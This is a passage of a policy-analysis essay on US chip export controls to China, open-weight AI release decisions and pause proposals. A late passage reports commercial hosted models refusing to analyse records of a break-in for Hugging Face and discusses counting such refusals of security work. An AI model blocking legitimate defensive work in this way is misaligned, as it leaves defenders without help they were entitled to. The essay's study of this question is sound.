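The US government then began to control whole categories of chips. In August 2022 it began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's A100 and H100 AI chips to China. In October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, restricted advanced AI chips, the equipment for making them and technical help from Americans, whoever the Chinese customer was. Miller thinks the goal changed then from holding back Chinese technology in general to holding back Chinese AI. Officials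 had noticed that models improved predictably when developers trained them with more computing power. Japan and the Netherlands soon restricted equipment too. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the American rules, and BIS tightened them again in December 2024.

The government then both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for chip exports, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the system. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Under one condition in the Federal Register, a seller may ship to China at most half as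 many of a given chip as it ships to American users. Lawfare called these changes a "policy roller coaster". In June 2026 the administration also briefly restricted Anthropic's AI models.

Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries already needed a licence to buy advanced chips, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing*, but they could still rent them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of computing performance. That is the performance of about 760 H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced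 chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many sales to American companies there.

Officials and economists have described the aim of the chip export controls in different ways. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the November rule is meant to stop people from getting around existing restrictions. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026). In *Throwing sand in the chips* (2026), Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, economists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, think the main objective has moved from national security towards economic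 and geopolitical rivalry.

A single decision can serve one policy aim and damage another. Selling H200s to China probably helps Chinese AI developers, which works against the aim of the October 2022 export controls. But it also gives those developers less reason to buy from Huawei, which may help American companies stay ahead.

### Trade

Trade is the effect researchers can measure best, because customs agencies record it every month. Bonnet and colleagues studied exports of 32 kinds of chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment from the United States, the European Union, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Their data run from January 2017 to August 2024 and cover four rounds of American controls.

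They used difference-in-differences with an extra layer of comparison. Suppose American sales of restricted chips to China fall by 15%. Sales to China of products that no rule covers fall by 10%, which suggests that Chinese demand was weak anyway. In the rest of the world, sales of the restricted chips rise by 20%, while sales of the other products stay flat. Without the controls, the method predicts that sales of the restricted chips to China would have changed by a factor of:

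0.90 × 1.20 = 1.08

They actually changed by a factor of 0.85. Since 0.85/1.08 is about 0.79, the estimated effect is a fall of 21%, not 15%.

In the real data, Bonnet and colleagues estimated that the controls cut American chip exports to China by about 21%. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 39% to no change. For trade that continued, they found a larger and more certain fall of 36%.

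American exports of chipmaking equipment showed no clear change, but equipment exports to China from the other six economies rose by 66.2%, or roughly $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the EU, 94% for Singapore and 65% for Japan. Taiwan's equipment exports to China fell by 38% and its chip exports by 26%, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to its close ties with the American chip industry.

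The 66.2% figure depends on how much of the rise the controls caused. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader families of products, the estimate fell to about 37%. China was subsidising its chip industry at the time, and if the subsidies raised demand specifically for the restricted kinds of machine, the method would count that increase as an effect of the controls.

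Bonnet and colleagues conclude that the extra equipment partly undermined the policy. That is plausible, but Chinese firms may have stockpiled some of it. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls during 2023, and Chinese firms had reason to buy before the rules became stricter. If they did, imports should have fallen later, but the data end too early to show whether that happened. Chinese buyers also could not get EUV machines from ASML, so they reportedly bought more of the older models still available.

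The 21% figure does not show how many AI chips China lost either. Customs codes do not separate AI chips from many ordinary ones. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so many never count as American exports. The fall in Taiwan's chip exports may therefore be better evidence.

### What the controls cost companies

Crosignani and colleagues studied what happens to American suppliers when the US government puts one of their Chinese customers on an export control list. They compared these suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

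The suppliers cut ties with unlisted Chinese customers as well as listed ones, perhaps because they feared that the unlisted customers would pass the goods on or be listed next. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than they otherwise would have, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new relationships in China. Over the next three years they did not find replacements in the United States or in friendly countries. Their revenue, profits and employment fell, though their investment did not clearly change.

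Share prices fell too. Crosignani and colleagues found that after 250 listings between 2010 and 2022, the shares of the 156 affected suppliers dropped about 2.5% more than general market movements would explain, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Share prices reflect what investors expect, but the fall in revenue suggests that investors were at least partly right.

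When analysing company accounts, the researchers left out 17 of the 156 cases because the first listing had not produced the supplier's worst share-price reaction. That choice makes a finding of damage more likely, although they report similar but noisier results with every case included. Most of the listings came before the countrywide rules of October 2022, so the $130 billion is not the cost of those rules.

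Other research supports the same conclusion. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 study published by the US Census Bureau, examines the 2014 US restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected firms exported less of their other products, sold less to other countries and had lower average payrolls.

In CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a supporter of the controls accepts that they cost American companies money but argues that what matters is whether competitors gain on them. The danger, on this view, is that foreign firms fill the gap and help China reach the frontier sooner. Crosignani and colleagues found some evidence that this happens. Foreign suppliers not bound by the controls earned more after their Chinese customers were listed, and the listed companies formed new links with Chinese suppliers. Jesse Schreger of Columbia University described a similar pattern in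 Columbia Business School's *Which Chokepoint Wins in a Game of Geoeconomic Top Trumps?* (2026). *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, by Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), notes that researchers know less about the finances of the Chinese targets.

These losses are part of the cost of the controls, but they are no guide to how much harm the controls prevent.

### Chip production and smuggling

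Chinese chipmakers publish little about their output of AI chips, so these figures are rough. Miller cites Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's testimony that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. In 2024, China legally imported about a million chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the export rules. A shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained more than two million from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, before the scheme ended in 2024. On these figures, the shell company was Huawei's biggest source of chips.

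Miller argues that if the sale of an EUV machine to SMIC had not been blocked, SMIC would have bought many more and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. It is well documented that the sale was planned and that the Dutch government stopped it. The rest of the argument depends on how fast SMIC would have learned to use the machines and how much Beijing would have spent. Even so, the blocked sale is the strongest evidence that any of the controls held China back, because it denied SMIC a machine that only one company sells.

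Critics reply that the controls made China build its own industry faster. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* cites a May 2026 assessment by CSIS, a Washington think tank, that each tightening led China to invest more state money in domestic production. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency. But investment and targets do not measure chip production. Bonnet and colleagues found that Chinese production capacity, if anything, expanded during the controls. They thought industrial policies Beijing had planned long before probably contributed.

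Smuggling is even harder to measure, because undetected cases go uncounted. Both sides can cite it, since every smuggled chip is a failure of enforcement, but buyers would not bother to smuggle chips they could easily replace. An expert quoted by The Cipher Brief thinks the controls still work because they "impose a large differential cost on China's AI development". Checking this would require knowing the prices Chinese laboratories actually pay, which few outsiders do. Miller also cites reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, which is odd if chips are scarce. Badly run state data centres may explain some of this, and he suggests the controls themselves may have led state firms to buy chips they did not need.

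### What Chinese developers did

If American chips and models become harder to get, Chinese developers might turn to software that nobody can take away from them. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for this shift on GitHub by counting forks, which are copies of a project that other developers make to change it or build on it.

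Around major American policy announcements, forks of language-model projects linked to China rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week, or about one extra fork every seven weeks. For projects linked to the United States, the rise was 0.012, or about one extra fork every year and a half. The difference was largest around announcements of chip restrictions. Chinese researchers also began to publish relatively more on methods that save computing power.

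Jin and colleagues rightly call this an association and do not claim that the controls caused it. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rules, and interest in language models would have jumped in China without any controls. Chinese policy had also encouraged open-source software for years. Comparing Chinese projects with those in countries not targeted by the controls, such as India, would help separate these causes. Forks also measure activity rather than the quality of models.

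### The gap between Chinese and American models

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how far Chinese models lag American ones by finding how much earlier an American model reached each leading Chinese model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. In early 2026 it put the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found in September 2025 that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Commerce Department runs both CAISI and the controls, so independent confirmation of CAISI's findings is important.

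Both estimates are older than Kimi K3, which beat the leading published American models on some benchmarks. American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap between laboratories may be larger than the gap between published models.

Miller concluded in 2025 that the chip controls had "not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality", because Chinese and American models scored about the same. Similar scores do not show this, because Chinese models might have scored higher without the controls. Miller compares Chinese chip production with what it would have been without controls, but he compares Chinese models with American ones.

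The controls' effect on how many people can use Chinese models is easier to see. DeepSeek restricted access to its service in 2025 after a surge of users, and Moonshot stopped taking subscribers in 2026 because it lacked computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang had an interest in looser controls, but the shortages are consistent with his claim. Chinese companies may therefore be able to train a strong model but struggle to serve it to millions of customers.

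### Two rival counterfactuals

Supporters of the controls often assume that China would have caught up with the United States in AI, or overtaken it, if it could have bought all the chips it wanted. Their best evidence is the blocked EUV machine and the shortages at DeepSeek and Moonshot. Their case would be weaker if Chinese laboratories with plenty of chips did no better than those short of them, or if company records showed that a lack of data or skilled researchers, rather than chips, had limited the largest training runs.

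The H200 sales offer a partial test. If Chinese laboratories receive many H200s and the gap does not shrink, chips were probably not the main obstacle. The test requires knowing which laboratories received the chips, and the government has that information. In November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish information on licence applications for Nvidia and AMD chips, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

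Critics such as Jensen Huang argue that the controls drove Chinese customers to Chinese suppliers, and that China would otherwise have stayed dependent on American chips. Crosignani and colleagues' finding that listed companies turned to domestic suppliers supports this argument. The best evidence against it would be Chinese firms replacing American products that Washington never restricted. Miller describes something close to this in the market for older, simpler chips. China could freely buy the tools to make them, and its factories expanded so much that Western firms invested less. Beijing's plans for self-sufficiency also began before the 2022 controls.

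Chinese firms' response to the H200 offer also bears on this argument. If they rush to buy, the controls have not ended their dependence. A refusal could mean that the controls have permanently cost Nvidia a market, as critics argue, or only that Beijing told the firms to buy Chinese chips.

These two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because one is about AI models and the other is about chips. China could have caught up in AI while using only Nvidia hardware. Controls on chipmaking machines and controls on chips can also have opposite effects. Miller argues that the limits on machines kept China dependent on Nvidia, because Huawei could not get enough chips made at home to replace Nvidia's. The limits on Nvidia's chips give Chinese companies a reason to switch to domestic ones. Someone could therefore accept both accounts and want the United States to restrict the machines but sell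 the chips, and policy has moved roughly in that direction since the H200 decision.

Even people who think the controls slow China disagree about how much the delay matters. Wessner's *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) argues that they can delay Chinese progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that the value of the controls depends on whether transformative AI arrives within two or three years or takes a decade, by which time China may be making its own advanced chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* defends looser controls partly because AI progress seemed to have reached a plateau. The models of 2026 have disproved that premise, which weakens this case for loosening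 the controls.

### Distillation and better algorithms

Chinese models may also have caught up for reasons that have little to do with chips, such as distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed American official saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation cannot easily account for the benchmarks on which K3 came first, because it better explains how a model gets close to a stronger one than how it overtakes it.

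Better algorithms are another reason. Suppose American laboratories have R times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and better methods cut the computing needed for any given level of ability by a factor of g each year. If both sides learn the new methods at the same time, the Chinese laboratories reach each level later by about:

ln(R) / ln(g) years

If China has a tenth of the leader's computing power and methods improve threefold each year, it reaches the frontier about 25 months late. If methods improve sixfold, the delay is about 15 months. So a policy could deprive China of 90% of its computing power and still leave it little more than a year behind. A short delay is therefore weak evidence that the controls failed to reduce China's computing power, though it may be good evidence that reducing it achieves less than supporters hoped.

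Neither explanation is fully separate from the controls, because a laboratory that is short of chips has more reason to distil other companies' models and to look for efficient methods. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the American limits. If the shortage led DeepSeek to better methods, the resulting gain is an effect of the controls and reduces their benefit to the United States. If DeepSeek would have found those methods anyway, an estimate of its progress without the controls should include the same gain, and the controls may have worked better than the scores suggest.

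### A bill to make the government report

The government could supply some of the missing evidence. On 15 April 2026, Representatives Greg Stanton and Darrell Issa introduced H.R. 8287, the *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*. If it becomes law, the State Department's intelligence bureau would have 360 days to send Congress a report on all American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. BIS and the Director of National Intelligence would help prepare the report, which would be public, with a classified annex if necessary.

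For each control, officials would have to state its original purpose and whether other countries had adopted it. They would have to assess, with figures where possible, its effects on China's military, advanced chip supply, chip industry and AI capabilities, including computing capacity. They would have to assess what it cost American companies and whether the lost sales went to allied or Chinese competitors. They would also have to decide whether the control had been effective, whether it still was, and whether supplies from elsewhere had undermined it.

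The most useful part of the bill is the requirement to state each control's original purpose, because it prevents officials from choosing a goal afterwards to suit the result. But the bill does not require them to state what they think would have happened without each control, so two officials could agree on China's present computing capacity and still disagree about whether a control worked. The bill also asks for a list of controls that failed to constrain China, but the list can omit any that did not also do disproportionate harm to American industry.

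The bill's opening section calls for "rigorous, data-driven evaluation" but also answers part of the question in advance. It calls the controls "critical" for national security and the AI race, and says that they "have impacted" China's military modernisation, chip industry and AI development. It does not give the size or direction of the impact, so a critic who thinks the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking could agree with the second statement.

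The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8287 by 43 votes to none on 22 April (*Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). It rejected a further amendment 25 to 19. At the same meeting it voted 36 to 8 for a separate bill to restrict more chipmaking equipment, without waiting for any report. AIP's bill tracker, *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026), showed no further action on H.R. 8287 by June.

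If enacted, the bill would put a burden of production on the government but no burden of persuasion. A control found ineffective in the report would stay in force until BIS or Congress removed it.

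## Open-weight releases and the choice of baseline

The US government has tightened and loosened its chip controls several times, but nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published. When the government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could switch the model off for everyone because it had never released the weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, eleven days after the launch, and cannot withdraw them now. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a significant barrier to many casual users, but determined people can still find copies elsewhere or keep their own.

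Evidence can therefore affect a release only if it arrives beforehand. The usual approach is to estimate the model's marginal risk, meaning what it would add to what people can already do. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), which the British government coordinated with experts from 30 countries, noted a "high-level consensus" in favour of this approach. The estimate depends on what counts as already available.

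### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to deliberate misuse, comparing open models with closed ones and older tools. It proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk. An analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then estimates the risk without open models and identifies existing defences. Next the analyst looks for evidence that open models increase the risk and considers how easily defenders could adapt. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions.

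Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each about a different misuse, such as phishing, voice-cloning scams or biological weapons, against these steps and found six incomplete. They stressed that this did not make the six studies wrong, but that on their own they could not show that open models had increased the danger. An incomplete study does not show that the danger is small either.

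They also applied the method to two threats, and the results show that it does not automatically clear open models. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. This judgment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open models had made the images much easier to produce and people had already suffered harm.

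Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the six steps do not weigh the risk of a release against its benefits, or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model. They also acknowledged that the steps cover only dangers somebody has thought of.

### An inconclusive finding in 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department for a report on open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published it in July 2024 as *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds of concern and act if necessary. It also warned that measuring the marginal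 risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even if one could forecast perfectly how good the models would become.

Although the conclusion sounds neutral, it left developers legally free to publish weights, as they had been before the report. In effect, supporters of restriction had the burden of proof and had not met it. If Congress had already required a licence to publish weights, the same finding would have left that requirement in place.

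The agency had a reasonable case for monitoring, since the open models of 2024 were much weaker than today's. But developers kept releasing models while the government monitored them, and each release was permanent. The agency suggested treating the abilities of leading closed models as an early warning, because open models would probably match them within months or years. Commenters estimated the delay at six to eighteen months, though Meta thought nobody could give a general estimate. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a gap of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. At the low end of that range, a government would have only four months after the warning to write a rule.

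### Who has tested the models

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since 2019, it also published a worst-case assessment. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded that attackers could not modify the larger model enough to reach the company's "High" level of danger in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. It also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

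*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the most dangerous version of its open-weight model that OpenAI could produce, which the company did not release. This version scored slightly higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the "High" level, on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. In further tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a leading DeepSeek model. On cybersecurity it did no better than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

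The researchers compared their own model at its most dangerous with rival open models that they had not modified in the same way. This probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion. However, OpenAI also set the danger threshold, chose most of the tests and decided whether to release the weights. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method but did not assess whether the company should release them.

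In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of their criteria for testing suited to open weights, and most met none.

Some Chinese developers now accept the case for testing. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. The paper advises developers to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because others can remove its safeguards and nobody can monitor its use. It reports that Z.AI let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, widened access later, and published the weights only after completing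 its safety evaluations. This is partly the company's description of its own conduct, but it shows that a developer can stage an open release.

Governments have tested some models too. On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published K3's weights, the British institute and its American counterpart released UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave K3 a set of 41 hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps:

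| Model | Score on the 41 tasks | Average steps completed out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| The best American closed models | Well above K3 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven of ten. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. The two institutes call the results preliminary, and nobody was defending the simulated network.

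### The same model against different baselines

K3 shows a clear increase over earlier open models, from 11 steps to 17. But attackers could already do better with the best closed models, if they could use those models freely. The institutes tested the closed models with their safeguards switched off, so the comparison with them is much less relevant to an attacker who cannot get around safeguards than to one who can.

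The institutes did not compare K3 with web search, or with a world in which nobody had published weights. Some invented numbers show how much those baselines could matter. Suppose that a new open model would raise a novice attacker's ability to 50 on some scale:

| Baseline | Novice's ability without the new model | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Other open models | 48 | 2 |
| Web search and ordinary software | 30 | 20 |
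| A world in which nobody had released an open model | 25 | 25 |

The last figure is lower than the one for web search because a search today also turns up tools and advice that people produced with earlier open models. All three comparisons could be accurate, yet a developer could cite the first to argue that the release is harmless, and a critic could cite the last to argue that it is reckless.

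The right baseline depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to publish its own model can take the other open models as given, so the relevant figure is 2. A government considering a rule for every developer cannot take future releases as given, because the rule would prevent some of them. It must still count the models already in circulation, since no rule can remove them. A world with no releases is a useful baseline for judging past policy, but it is no longer an option.

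Kapoor and colleagues' definition of marginal risk allows different baselines, including hypothetical ones. Analysts misapply it when they quote a marginal risk without naming the baseline, or when they use a company's baseline to judge a law.

### Many small additions

Comparing each release only with the one before it can hide a large change. Suppose a novice's ability starts at 30 and two companies take turns publishing models, each of which adds 3 points. A regulator approves any release that adds no more than 5 points to the best open model available. All ten releases pass, and together they add:

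(33 − 30) + (36 − 33) + … + (60 − 57) = 60 − 30 = 30 points

The novice's ability has doubled, although no single release came close to the limit. Under the same rule, ten releases could have added as many as 50 points.

The harm need not grow as steadily as a novice's ability. If a novice needs at least 50 points to carry out a serious attack, the first six releases are not enough, because they bring the total only to 48. The seventh brings it to 51. Its developer could truthfully say that the model added no more than the others, even though it made the attack possible.

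Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this problem and recommend that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point, as do Tse and colleagues, who want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated increase in risk calls for a different threshold.

A regulator could instead measure every release against the level on a fixed date. With a limit of 20 points above that level, the sixth release would pass and the seventh would not. But the seventh developer would be penalised for an increase that came mostly from other releases, and blocking its model would achieve little if a foreign company had already published one that scored 50. Defences may also improve, and if they improved by 3 points with every release, a novice would be no more likely to succeed at the end than at the start. A fixed baseline therefore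 needs regular updates to account for better defences, but not for worse threats.

### When others will publish anyway

The strongest argument against restraint by a single developer is that attackers will use another model instead. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Their opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without publishing comparable evaluations. Withholding gpt-oss would have kept that level of ability from the public for a few weeks at most.

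A national ban faces the same difficulty, because attackers could still download the model abroad. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, replies that governments ban many things criminals can still get, and that the bans still help. Most people download models from a hosting site or run them on a large cloud service, and American law can reach both. MacCarthy accepts that the law cannot easily reach suppliers abroad, and wants the United States to negotiate with China about them. For now, the US government apparently leaves open-weight models out of its voluntary safety reviews.

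MacCarthy's reply is convincing about casual users but weak against foreign intelligence services, which could easily find a copy. The argument from substitutes also has a weakness, because every developer can make it by citing the others, and it may be true of each developer alone but false of all of them together. In the earlier example, either company could say that withholding its next model would achieve almost nothing, because the other would soon publish one like it. If both withheld their models, the novice's ability would stop rising. An agreement or law binding both companies would therefore change what each could expect its own restraint to achieve.

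The argument also applies less to a model that outperforms other open models. K3 was the strongest open model the two institutes had tested on these tasks, so an attacker who needed the weights had no equal substitute at the time. Withholding such a model gains time until someone else publishes an equal one. The British institute sees the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and on that view a delay of a few months can be worthwhile.

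### Whom a restriction delays

Whether the extra time helps depends on who is waiting. Commey models three groups that might want a dual-use AI system. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or turn to a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include small organisations and volunteer software maintainers, who may have fewer ways round a restriction than state agencies do.

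Commey assumes that a group looking for a substitute has a constant chance of finding one at any time, at a rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is:

e^(−λt)

An immediate open release would raise a group's chance of having the ability at a given time by the chance that the group would otherwise still lack it. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers, who need about a year on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who need about 17 months. After one year, a release would add 39 percentage points to the attackers' chance and 50 to the defenders'. If the attackers' rate were 0.2 and the defenders' 1.5, it would add 82 points for the attackers and only 22 for the defenders. Opportunistic attackers with no other source would gain nearly 100 points under both sets of rates, so the case for withholding a model may depend more on them than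 on sophisticated attackers.

Amateurs may still be unable to run K3, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for it. But Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for others to use.

Commey compares four policies, counting benefits such as privacy and competition as well as harms, and tries 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

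| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Access only through the developer | Severe opportunistic misuse, and sophisticated attackers who are slow to find substitutes | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, everyone later | Fairly high opportunistic misuse | 31.3% |
| Immediate open release with safeguards | Moderate opportunistic misuse | 43.6% |
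| Immediate open release with few restrictions | Very low opportunistic misuse | 6.8% |

The safeguards matter even though experts can remove them, because they still deter some casual users. But they also hinder legitimate work.

The percentages depend on the range of assumptions Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Keeping the model behind the developer's own service was best in 7.7% of the combinations of assumptions with a narrow range and 32.3% with a wide one.

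Giving defenders the model first works only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders get a one-year head start and need five months on average to install protection, while attackers need about a year, defenders have a 70% chance of being protected in time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, the chance falls to 11%, and even an unlimited head start would hardly improve it. A company that promises to help defenders first should therefore report how quickly they are installing protection, because their speed matters more than the length of the head start.

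### What would have to be measured

Choosing among the four policies would require figures that Commey says nobody has. Analysts would need to know how long sophisticated attackers and defenders each take to get an adequate substitute, how long defenders then take to turn a model into working protection, and how often they succeed. Analysts would also need to know how many attackers only a public release would enable, how much harm those attackers would do, how much extra defensive work would come from giving the model to everyone, and how often the safeguards on hosted models block legitimate security work.

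Blocked security work is probably the easiest of these to measure, because companies that host models could count their refusals. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 break-in because commercial hosted models had refused to analyse the records of the attack, but one incident cannot show how common such refusals are. The number of attackers whom a public release would enable is much harder to estimate, because it depends on a guess about what those people would have done without the release. Test scores help little, since they measure what a model can do and not who would use it.

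### How much confidence to demand

People disagree about what to do while these figures are missing. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that "restrictions demand confident evidence". Its author would permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce. This extends to model weights the general argument that those who want restrictions should carry the burden of proof. The author's main worry is that restrictions would leave everyone dependent on a few companies for the best AI, unable to inspect it, adapt it or keep their data private. By then, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's models alone, which gives some idea of how much work a restriction might prevent.

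The commentary also argues that the size of a risk depends on the confidence of the estimate as well as on the probability and consequences of harm. That can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose experts think the chance of a 100-unit harm could equally well be 1% or 19%. The average is 10%, so the expected harm is 10 units. Multiplying by 0.3 for low confidence would reduce it to 3 units, but the 10% already takes the doubt into account. A restriction that does 4 units of harm of its own and prevents half of the expected harm would be worthwhile under the first estimate, where it prevents 5 units, but not under the second, where it prevents 1.5. Low confidence is a good reason to do more research or to suspect that the estimate is biased, but it is not by itself a reason to treat the risk as smaller.

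The author thought in 2025 that even the best models offered attackers only negligible advantages. K3's results make that view harder to defend, although success in an undefended simulation is not evidence of real attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much more risk open models pose than closed ones.

Özcan and colleagues take the opposite position and would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. They point out that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far does not show that open models are safe. The two sides still agree on a good deal. The AI Frontiers commentary accepts that governments could require outside evaluations and a written explanation of the decision before a release. The disagreement is over what should happen if those evaluations are inconclusive.

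The answer can differ between models. If a model is no more capable than open models already in circulation, withholding it prevents little harm, so publication is a sensible default. The case for waiting is strongest for a model that would clearly lead the other open models, because no substitute is available and a mistaken release cannot be undone. But delaying that model also sacrifices the most, since it would do the most to reduce people's dependence on closed systems. A staged release like that of GLM-5.3 would reduce this loss by giving some users access during the tests. The tests also have to finish early enough to affect the decision, and the four days between the K3 assessment and the release of the model's weights are too short for that.

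## Pauses and which mistake could be undone

Nobody can withdraw a model's weights after publication, but a company or government that pauses AI development can resume it. Many people who want a pause therefore think doubt should count in favour of pausing. Their case depends on how likely a pause is to end and whether it could do permanent harm.

### Who must show what to whom

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major laboratory did. The signatories wanted powerful systems built "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write safety protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would thus have had to meet the standard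 of proof used in criminal trials.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the same institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Developers would have to persuade scientists and the public, not a regulator. Nobody has said how to measure either condition, and a determined minority of experts could keep the prohibition in force.

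Senator Bernie Sanders went further in September 2026, when he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) called for an "immediate PAUSE on advanced AI development, and a permanent BAN on superintelligence". He gave no condition for ending either. Under a permanent ban, a developer with evidence of safety would still have to persuade Congress to repeal the law.

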